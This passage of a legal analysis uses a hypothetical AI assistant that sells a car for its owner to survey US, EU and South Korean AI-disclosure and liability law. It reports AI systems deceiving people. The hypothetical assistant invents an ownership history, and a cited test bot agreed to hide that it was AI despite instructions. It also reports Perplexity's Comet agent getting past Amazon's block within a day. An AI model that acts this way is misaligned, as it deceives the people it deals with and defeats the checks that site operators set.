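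In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, added by AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) connected the law with cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, but the law's wording is much broader.

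The law creates no new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. It gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence.

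Ana therefore couldn't defend herself in a Californian court just by saying that her assistant had acted on its own. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect it to invent an owner, or that the developer was more to blame. These arguments are hard to distinguish from the first, which defence lawyers will probably present as one of them. The statute also doesn't define "harm", so it is unclear whether losing a bargain on a car counts.

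### Mobley v. Workday

An American discrimination case suggests another way to hold developers liable, which is to treat the company behind the software as the agent. Workday sells human-resources software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it merely supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria.

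On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in the Northern District of California, let the claim proceed. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted Workday with suppliers of spreadsheets and email systems, who are not agents because employers have not delegated responsibility to them.

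She was also worried about a gap in liability. If a vendor secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers used it without knowing, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as the employers' agent. Ben has a similar problem if Ana can blame the assistant and the developer can say it had no part in the sale.

The ruling found the allegations sufficient for the case to continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In June 2026 Lin held that, under California's employment discrimination law, Workday's liability for its own part in the screening did not depend on its customers' liability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). The following month she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants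 could bring part of the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

By the same reasoning, the company that runs Ana's assistant could be her legal agent, since she delegated the bargaining with Ben to it. A company is a person in law, so the Restatement's exclusion of software would not apply. As her agent, the company would have a duty to Ana to respect her $9,000 limit. If its assistant openly represented Ana and made a sale that did not bind her, the company could owe Ben his $800 under § 6.10. Terms of service denying any agency would not settle the matter, because under § 1.02 the parties' label is not controlling.

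The harder obstacle is that an agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The developer would say it had agreed only to supply Ana with software, on the same terms it offers everyone else. Lin could read anti-discrimination statutes broadly to avoid a loophole, but a judge deciding a dispute over an ordinary car sale would have no such statute to rely on.

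## Bot-disclosure laws in the United States

Ben would be much better off if the first email had told him that an AI assistant was writing for Ana. In the United States, most rules requiring such a notice come from the states. Lawmakers wrote many of them with automated accounts and company chatbots in mind, and they are a rather poor fit for an assistant that shares its user's email account.

### California's 2018 law

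California was the first state to pass a bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, which took effect on 1 July 2019. Its main rule, section 17941 of the California *Business and Professions Code*, forbids using a bot to deceive people online in certain ways. The rule has several elements, and Ana's case might not meet most of them.

The law applies only to bots, which it defines as automated online accounts whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". This test looks at the account as a whole. Ana also writes to her sister and her bank from the same address, so her account is probably not a bot, even if the assistant wrote every word that Ben received. It could be a bot if she had opened a new address for the car and left it entirely to the assistant. Even then, she could argue that any email she had read and approved was the result of a person.

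The bot must also communicate with someone in California "online", which means on a public-facing website or application. Ana's advertisement is public, but her emails to Ben are private. A court might still consider the email service public-facing because anyone can sign up for it.

Intent is the hardest element to prove, and it has two parts. The user must intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, and must do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. Ana may never have thought about what Ben would assume. If she did, and kept quiet because she expected buyers to haggle harder with software, she meant to mislead him about who was writing, but not about the car. The false statement about a single owner doesn't satisfy the second part, because she didn't know the assistant had made it. A seller who hides the software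 in order to lie about the goods would satisfy both parts, but would already be committing fraud.

Finally, the purpose of the deception must be to encourage a purchase or sale in a "commercial transaction" or to influence a vote. A car clearly counts as goods, though Ana could argue that a private sale is not commercial.

Disclosure is a complete defence if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. A sentence at the top of the assistant's first email would probably be enough, and it would not have to mention Ana.

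The law imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms, which it defines as sites or applications with at least 10 million monthly American visitors for most of the past year. The ban applies regardless of this threshold, so a bot on a small forum can still break the law. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* adds that the law gives private individuals no right to sue, although they might try to sue under California's unfair competition law.

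### AB 410

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed to remove most of these obstacles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it identified itself as a bot in its first message, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about what it was. The duty would have applied regardless of the subject or the user's intent. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill would also have dropped the provision that protects platforms' service providers.

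It would probably have covered Ana. Its definition of a bot included an "application" as well as an account, provided that a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Generative AI produces all of the assistant's own messages, so under that definition the mixture of human and AI messages in Ana's account would have mattered much less.

The seller could still have avoided the duty to disclose by approving each email. *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, explains that Wilson agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. California already had a similar exemption for AI-written messages to patients that a licensed health professional has read or reviewed. That review is a professional act, but a seller might approve twenty emails in a minute without reading them. The bill did not specify how careful the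 review had to be.

Adding a notice to the first message is easy, but making sure that a bot never lies about being one is harder. The committee cited a 2024 *WIRED* test of a telephone bot from Bland AI that had instructions to disclose that it was AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot still agreed to hide this from the patient, saying that "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". The committee thought companies could find such failures by using software to generate large numbers of hostile prompts. It is reasonable to expect this of a chatbot company but not of Ana, although the bill would have put the duty on her as the person using the bot.

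The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the Assembly passed it. A Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025. With no later action on record, the bill lapsed when the two-year session ended in November 2026, leaving the 2018 rule unchanged.

### New Jersey, Maine, Utah and Colorado

Other states have dropped California's intent requirement. New Jersey lawmakers began with almost the same requirement but struck it out, as the drafting marks in the New Jersey Legislature's *A4563* show. The resulting rule, the New Jersey Legislature's *Notification relative to communication, interaction when using a bot* (2023), requires disclosure at the outset whenever someone uses an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to request support in elections.

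Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires anyone who uses a bot "or other computer technology" in trade or commerce with a consumer to disclose this if the consumer might otherwise think it was human. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), nobody has to prove that the bot misled or injured a consumer.

In Utah, by contrast, a seller using generative AI generally has to disclose it only if the consumer asks. Since May 2025, the request must be "clear and unambiguous", according to the law firm Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. Members of regulated occupations who use AI in high-risk interactions, such as giving financial or health advice, must disclose it prominently at the start, even if the consumer doesn't ask.

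Colorado replaced its first AI act before it took effect. That act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), would have required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with certain AI systems, unless this was obvious. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts on 1 January 2027 and requires notice when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. The new act contains no general duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

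| State | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Must the user intend to mislead? | When | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Anyone using an online bot | Selling or advertising merchandise or real estate; seeking support in an election | No | At the outset | Civil penalty |
| Maine | Anyone using a bot or similar technology in trade or commerce with a consumer | The consumer might think it is human | No | Not specified | Counts as an unfair trade practice |
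| Utah | Sellers using generative AI in consumer transactions; members of regulated occupations | A clear request; for regulated occupations, a high-risk interaction | No | When asked; at the start of a high-risk interaction | Penalties, with a safe harbour if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout |
| Colorado (from 2027) | Businesses using automated technology for consequential decisions | The technology materially influences the decision | No | Before the decision, with details within 30 days if it goes against the consumer | Up to $20,000 per violation, often after 60 days to correct it |

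All four states put the duty to disclose on the person or business using the software, whereas the European Union's AI Act puts its main duty on the provider. The state laws require disclosure only of the use of AI, so a bot that identified itself as software but did not name its principal would comply.

### Ana's assistant and a dealership's assistant

*An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (New Jersey Legislature, 2019) comes closest to covering Ana. It applies to any "person", which on its face includes a private seller, and it applies whether or not she meant to hide the assistant. But it again defines a bot by the activity of its account, all or substantially all of which must be "not directly generated by a live natural person". Ana writes her own emails to her sister and her bank from the account, so it probably falls outside the definition.

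If Ana had opened a separate address for the car, New Jersey's wording would be stricter than California's. An email that the assistant wrote and Ana approved is arguably the result of a person, but no live person directly generated it. Her approval might therefore satisfy California's law but not New Jersey's.

In Maine, the mixed account would not help Ana, because the rule there covers any computer technology that might mislead a consumer. The law probably still does not apply to her, even though Ben is just as misled as a dealership's customer would be, because someone who sells her own car once is not normally engaged in trade or commerce.

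Utah's consumer rules are also aimed at people who sell regularly. Even if they applied to Ana, she would have to disclose the AI only if Ben asked whether he was dealing with one, and nothing in the emails gives him a reason to ask. Colorado's law does not treat the sale of a car as a consequential decision, so Ana would have no duty there either.

Suppose Ben instead emails a dealership whose AI assistant answers every message to the sales address as "Mike". In New Jersey, the dealership must disclose the assistant at the outset, at least if the address counts as online. If human staff wrote half the emails from that address, the dealership could argue, like Ana, that the account is not a bot. That would be strange, because Ben would find it even harder to tell which emails came from software.

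Maine's rule more clearly covers the dealership, because the dealership is plainly engaged in trade and the name "Mike" would lead a reasonable customer to expect a human. In Utah, the assistant could keep calling itself Mike until Ben clearly asked whether Mike was a person.

A violation of California's law would still be difficult to prove. An invented salesman is good evidence that the dealership meant to mislead customers about the bot's identity, but a prosecutor would also have to show that it did so to deceive them about the content of the emails. A dealership that described its cars accurately and used "Mike" only to seem friendly could legally keep using the persona.

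In Colorado, the dealership could use software to haggle without telling anyone. If it also used software to help decide whether Ben qualified for a loan, the new act would require a notice about that decision, though a prominent public notice linked near where customers apply would be enough. Ben could therefore know that an algorithm had assessed his credit and still think Mike was human.

New Jersey's rule could also apply to bots that work for buyers, because it covers communication "in connection with" a sale, whichever side the bot is on. It could cover CarEdge's AI negotiator, which writes to dealers from an alias address. If software generates nearly everything sent from that address, the address looks much more like a bot than Ana's account does. Maine's rule protects consumers, so it would not help a dealer who received those emails.

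No bot-disclosure provision in California, New Jersey or Colorado expressly voids a sale because the seller failed to disclose a bot. Even if a dealership broke one of these laws, Ben would need contract or tort law to get out of the deal or recover his loss.

### Companion-chatbot laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which are mostly AI systems designed to maintain a human-like relationship with their users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are communicating with AI and to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most also add protections for children.

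These laws respond to the danger that people will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot or trust it too much, so the notices go to the person who talks to it. In Ana's case they would go to Ana, who chose the assistant and already knows that it is software. Washington's law goes furthest, by requiring providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Ben could try to argue that he became a user by exchanging emails with the assistant, but he never opened the service or agreed to use it.

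Some of these laws could still apply to a general assistant like Ana's. Colorado's new chatbot act covers publicly available AI that primarily simulates human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The version the House considered in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), required a notice at the start of each day's use and either a permanent label or a reminder every three hours. Under such a rule, the assistant could keep reminding Ana that it was not human while writing to Ben as if it were her. The House version also excluded software designed primarily for shopping, payments or customer service, and eleven of the twelve states have exceptions for business or other narrow uses, so a dealership's sales assistant would usually fall outside these laws too.

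### Federal rules on calls and deception

Federal law is stricter about telephone calls than about emails. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling does not affect emails, but if Ana's assistant called Ben in a synthetic copy of her voice, it might matter whether he had given her his number and what he had agreed to.

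California also regulates machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live human voice must first name any business the call represents and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message. The caller must also disclose if the recording uses an artificial voice. Unlike the bot laws, this rule combines AI disclosure with principal disclosure.

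The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in any medium. According to DLA Piper, a business may have to disclose a chatbot under this standard if customers would not expect one and its presence is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. State consumer protection laws impose a similar standard. Regulators usually do not have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone.

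This gives a regulator a better case against "Mike" than California's bot law does. It would be harder to establish whether customers would have acted differently if they had known he was software. Someone negotiating with a salesman may care a good deal, but someone asking for opening hours probably won't. The FTC's authority mainly concerns businesses, so it is unlikely to cover a single private sale like Ana's.

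### The compelled-speech objection

Disclosure laws compel speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised this objection to AB 410. It argued that a rule covering all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest. Some bots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, and the group pointed out that people also write the code for more sophisticated ones.

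The California committee replied that generative AI is less closely connected to human speech. The programmer of a scripted chatbot knows what it will say, but nobody writes or predicts each sentence a large language model produces. The committee relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggests that a human's constitutional protection may weaken as AI makes more of the expressive choices. It also quoted Eugene Volokh and other legal scholars, who accept that AI output may convey someone's ideas if that person has carefully shaped it.

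This reply is somewhat awkward when an assistant writes as its user. Contract law will probably treat the emails to Ben as Ana's own acts, so it would be odd to say they are too remote from her to count as her speech. The two positions are consistent, because a person can be responsible for a machine's output without having expressed anything through it. But a user who gives her assistant detailed instructions about what to write can fairly claim the words as her own speech.

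The committee's other argument applies regardless of whose speech a bot's output is. Courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than bans on speech and often uphold them. Under AB 410, a bot could have discussed any subject as long as it identified itself. The argument is strongest in commerce, because the Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that states may require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information to prevent deception. The statement "An AI assistant wrote this email" seems to meet that description.

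Maine's rule is therefore fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because it is limited to trade with consumers. New Jersey's rule on election messages is more vulnerable, since political speech receives the strongest protection. AB 410 would have been even more vulnerable, because it would have covered someone who used a bot to post poems or religious arguments under a pseudonym. The committee accepted that some applications of the bill might raise free-speech problems. California's 2018 law avoids most of these problems through its intent requirements, since the First Amendment does not protect fraud, but those requirements also make the law so hard to enforce.

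### Federal efforts to override state laws

The larger threat to state AI laws has come from the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

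On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's original AI act, partly on First Amendment grounds. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, as the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) reports. The department argued that the act's provisions on algorithmic discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and did not challenge bot notices.

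The case may still delay Colorado's replacement act. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce either version until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. That request is due within 28 days of the attorney general's formal rulemaking. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on draft rules for 26 October 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Enforcement could therefore begin well after the act takes effect in January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC is dissatisfied with the narrower act.

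In September 2026, Tobey and colleagues wrote that Congress was still considering several proposals on AI and chatbots. If Congress overrode the states' AI-specific laws, the FTC would keep its general authority over deception. A dealership that passed its software off as Mike could therefore still face a federal case. Ana would have even less reason to worry about a duty to tell Ben.

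## The European Union's disclosure rule for AI agents

If Ana and Ben lived in the European Union, the company behind Ana's assistant would have to make sure Ben knew software was writing to him. Ana would have no such duty. This duty comes from Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name.

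According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The rule exempts interactions where this is obvious and certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and to reach the person no later than the first interaction. Unlike California's SB 1001, the rule applies even if nobody meant to deceive and nothing was for sale.

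Article 50(1) is two sentences long and doesn't mention agents. The detail comes from guidelines whose content the Commission approved on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

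### What the assistant must tell Ben

The guidelines are in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). Paragraph 31 covers agents that can interact with people while making bookings, managing correspondence, or negotiating or concluding contracts. Ana's assistant fits this description well. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are artificial, which is all the American bot laws require, and also to name the person on whose behalf they are acting. The Commission reasons that people need to know where a message comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

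A provider often can't predict whom its agent will deal with. An assistant selling a car, for example, might write to a person, fill in a web form or negotiate with another agent. When the provider can't predict this, it must build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one who represents a company. Conventus Law, commenting on a similar passage in an earlier draft, said it shifted the rule from requiring disclosure where contact with a person is certain to requiring it where contact is plausible.

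The agent should also tell its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when the user authorises something or receives a report. That would remind Ana that she is dealing with software, but it would not require the assistant to ask her before accepting $8,200.

Providers can choose the form of the notice. One of the Commission's examples is an email from an agent with an AI label at the top. Paragraph 38 lists several forms that are not enough on their own:

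- a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions;
- a watermark or other mark that only a machine can read;
- a general statement that services on a website use AI;
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs";
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant".

The last of these matters most for Ana. If the emails ended with "Ana's assistant", Ben might think a person wrote them. If the first email opened with "I am an AI assistant writing on behalf of Ana", he would know that he was dealing with an AI and whom it represented.

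One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children. Under paragraph 40, providers must also ensure the system discloses what it is whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused. Suppose Ben overlooks the label and writes, "Did you drive it to work every day?" The assistant should explain that it is software instead of answering "Yes, I did."

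The draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May only "encouraged" providers to ensure that such questions were answered. The final version is stricter and may be hard to satisfy. The Bland AI telephone bot would break its instruction to disclose that it was AI, so a provider can't rely on such an instruction alone.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. The provider must show that the average member of the system's likely audience, if reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, would recognise the system as AI. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if all its players would recognise it as AI. People's general knowledge that AI agents exist is not enough. Providers also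 can't rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others to whom the use of AI would be less obvious.

Almost any adult could be interested in a used car, and an email in Ana's name gives buyers reason to think a human wrote it. The exception therefore would not cover her assistant, even if the emails were so well organised that Ben had become suspicious.

### Must an agent say whom it works for?

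The Act supports paragraph 31's requirement that agents disclose that they are AI. The Act does not use the word "agent", but software that writes emails to people and answers their replies is plainly an AI system that interacts directly with them. The Act gives less support for principal disclosure, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and nothing else in Article 50 requires the system to name its user. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

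The requirement to disclose the person an agent acts for was also added late. The May draft required agents to disclose only that they were AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists the new wording on agents among the main additions to the final version.

Law firms have described the disclosure rule with varying confidence. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* calls the Commission's reading of Article 50(1) "decisively agentic", and both it and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* report that agents must disclose their principals. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* is more cautious, noting that the extent of the Commission's expectations is not obvious from Article 50 and that much of the detail appears only in the guidelines.

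The best argument for the Commission's reading is the purpose of the rule. According to the Commission, Recital 132 of the Act is meant to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust a system. A customer who opens a chatbot on an airline's website already knows whose chatbot it is, but someone who receives an email from an unfamiliar agent may not. Jonas Kgomo knew that Christopher was an AI agent but couldn't tell who, if anyone, had sent it to him, so the AI disclosure did little to help him decide whether to trust the offer. The Commission also says Article 50 aims to reduce impersonation and fraud, which are easier when nobody knows whom an agent represents.

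The argument against it starts with the wording of Article 50, which states what each notice must convey. The legislature could easily have added the user's identity. According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered using the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, to introduce concepts for agents, but decided against it. It is awkward for the Commission to add a duty through guidelines after passing up a chance to propose amendments on agents. A provider facing a large fine could fairly object that it could not have found the duty in the Act.

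The Commission's explanations are also inconsistent. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, which sets out the substance of the notice, mentions only the system's "artificial, non-human nature". *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a Commission FAQ page, describes the provider's duty without mentioning principals.

Principal disclosure would also restrict acting for an undisclosed principal, which agency law has long allowed. It would end the anonymity that CarEdge offers car buyers. Someone selling a car while hiding from a violent former partner might have a stronger reason than those buyers to stay anonymous. The guidelines make no exception for such people, and they don't explain whether the agent has to give a name or could just say "a private seller".

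A court would probably uphold the duty to disclose that an agent is an AI, but it might well overturn a fine based only on a failure to name the principal. Cautious providers will probably disclose both anyway, because the Commission wrote the guidelines partly to help the authorities that enforce the Act.

The dispute matters less for businesses, because EU consumer law already requires traders to identify themselves before a consumer makes an online contract, and the Commission notes that consumer law applies alongside Article 50(1). It matters more for private users, though not much for Ana. Her name is already on every email, so Ben only needs to be told about the software.

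### Emails that Ana reads first

Article 50(1) applies only when the AI interacts with a person directly. Under paragraph 30, writing and sending messages can count as direct interaction, but helping a human write them does not. The Commission gives the example of a customer service representative who uses an AI tool to communicate with customers. If Ana's assistant drafts a reply, and she reads it, corrects the number of owners and sends it, Ben is dealing with Ana. He need not be told about the assistant, even if it wrote nearly every word.

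If the assistant sends the same reply while Ana is asleep, Ben is dealing directly with the AI and must be told so. This difference fits fairly well with the rules on who is bound, since an email that Ana has read and sent is hers without special rules on attribution.

In a passage that was not in the May draft, the Commission warns that companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. Ana's ability to open her sent folder therefore does not remove the need for disclosure. Where a service mixes human and AI messages, the provider must ensure that the AI-generated ones are disclosed as such, unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main people in the conversation.

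This test works better for personal email than California's, which is whether nearly all of an account's activity is automated. Under the guidelines, the result depends on who reviewed and sent the email to Ben, whatever else Ana uses the account for.

The guidelines do not define a proper review for this purpose, but they do define human review for Article 50(4), which requires organisations and professionals to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need the label if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgment, and must deliberately examine the substance of the text. Correcting the spelling does not count, and neither does a superficial check of an article that another AI system has already edited.

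The standard can't be quite the same for private emails. Ana has no professional judgment about cars, but she knows how many owners hers has had, her asking price and when she is free on Saturday. A sensible test would be whether she read the whole email and had a real chance to change it. If she did, she would probably have noticed the false statement that the car has had only one owner. If she approved twenty messages from her phone's lock screen after seeing the first line of each, she would have reviewed little of their content.

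The provider has the disclosure duty, but Ana decides how carefully to read, and the provider's software can record that she opened a draft and pressed send but not whether she was paying attention. The most workable design is probably to label everything the agent sends by itself and omit the label when the user has opened the full draft and sent it. In Gmail, Claude already asks for approval by default, so the label could appear whenever a user has turned that step off. Some carelessly approved emails would go unlabeled. But if every AI-assisted email had a label, recipients would soon learn very little from it, since it would also appear on emails that their senders had read and corrected.

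Suppose Ben also has an assistant, and the two programs negotiate. The rule does not cover background traffic between machines if its output isn't intended to reach a person. An email to Ben's inbox is hard to describe as background traffic of this kind, because he may open it himself. Paragraph 31 also covers agents that reach people through other agents. Under it, Ben's assistant should disclose itself to him when it relies on output from another AI system. A report that "the seller accepts $8,200" should therefore not leave him thinking that two humans have agreed on the price.

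### Ana, the dealership and the missing label

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Paragraph 19 of the guidelines treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings a person economic benefit, or if it is part of a business, trade or freelance work. Selling one's own car once is a personal activity. If Ana used an AI agent to buy and resell a car every month, she would be a deployer.

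This would change little for Ben, because Article 50(1) does not bind deployers either. Their duties under Article 50 concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest, none of which covers an email about a used car. Paragraph 20 confirms that the personal-use exclusion does not release the provider, so the company behind Ana's assistant has the same duty whether its customer is a private seller or a dealer.

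The disclosure duty falls on the assistant's provider, which may not be the dealership whose assistant signs its emails as "Mike." If the dealership uses another company's product as supplied, that company is the provider and has to prevent the assistant from passing as human. If the dealership builds the assistant for its own use and puts it into service under its own name, the dealership becomes the provider. Reed Smith advises businesses to check whether modifying or rebranding someone else's system would make them providers too.

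Users could be tempted to remove the notice if they don't count as providers. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* observes that deployers may have to cooperate for a disclosure to work, although the duty is not theirs. Ana might tell her assistant, "Don't mention that you're an AI, it puts buyers off." Article 50(1) does not forbid her to say that. But the provider must keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it, so an assistant that obeyed her would probably put its provider in breach.

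The provider could train the model to refuse, or have the email software add the label after the model finishes writing. The second method is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Ana could still copy the text into a new email and send it herself, but she would at least have had a chance to read it first.

A dealership that removed the label would take a greater risk. Reed Smith warns that a missing or misleading AI disclosure could count as a misleading omission under consumer protection law, which applies to traders whether or not they are providers.

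### Fines and enforcement

A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the assistant and the general-purpose model underneath it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Anyone, including Ben, may complain to a market surveillance authority. But Article 50 doesn't give him damages or cancel the sale, so he would have to seek either remedy under contract or consumer law.

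Enforcement was still at an early stage in August 2026. Reed Smith reported that scrutiny of synthetic content came mainly from consumer and data protection authorities, and described enforcement by market surveillance authorities as yet to begin. Some national regulators have started by giving advice. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains the duty to providers in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, which uses the Commission's conditions and mentions agents.

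Providers also have no officially recognised way to prove that they comply with Article 50(1). About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, but the code covers marking and labelling content, not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Each provider must therefore work out its own method and defend it if an authority asks.

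### South Korea

South Korea's notice duty is older. Its AI Basic Act and the accompanying decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that "users" are those who receive the product or service. Ana fits that definition, but Ben receives only an email, so the advance notice probably isn't for him.

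The company must also label the output as the work of generative AI. This could help Ben, because he would receive a label inside the email. But Shin & Kim note that a company may use a machine-readable label if it also gives a notice at least once, for example by text or voice message. If notifying Ana is enough, the only label on Ben's email could be one he can't see.

The Act is stricter about realistic imitations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies must give clear notice of AI-generated sound, images or video that people would find hard to distinguish from human work. That list does not include text, so Ben would have a better claim to a notice if the assistant telephoned him in a convincing copy of Ana's voice than if it wrote to him in her name.

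## How an agent identifies itself and proves its authority to a website

Suppose Ana also asks her assistant to buy her a bicycle helmet. The assistant now deals with an online shop's servers instead of a person like Ben. The kind of email label that Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires wouldn't help, because nobody at the shop reads the incoming traffic. The shop needs a signal that its software can recognise, and it may also want proof that Ana has allowed the assistant to spend her money.

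Many agents use the customer's own login without identifying themselves or proving their authority to act. Amazon sued to stop Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping in its store this way.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A browser sends a short description of itself, called a user-agent string, with every page request, and an agent can use this string to identify itself. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant.

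According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that all agents in its store must act transparently and that Comet was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

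Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

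The appeal depended on how information moved between three sets of computers:

1. A user logs in to Amazon through Comet, which runs on her own computer, and asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
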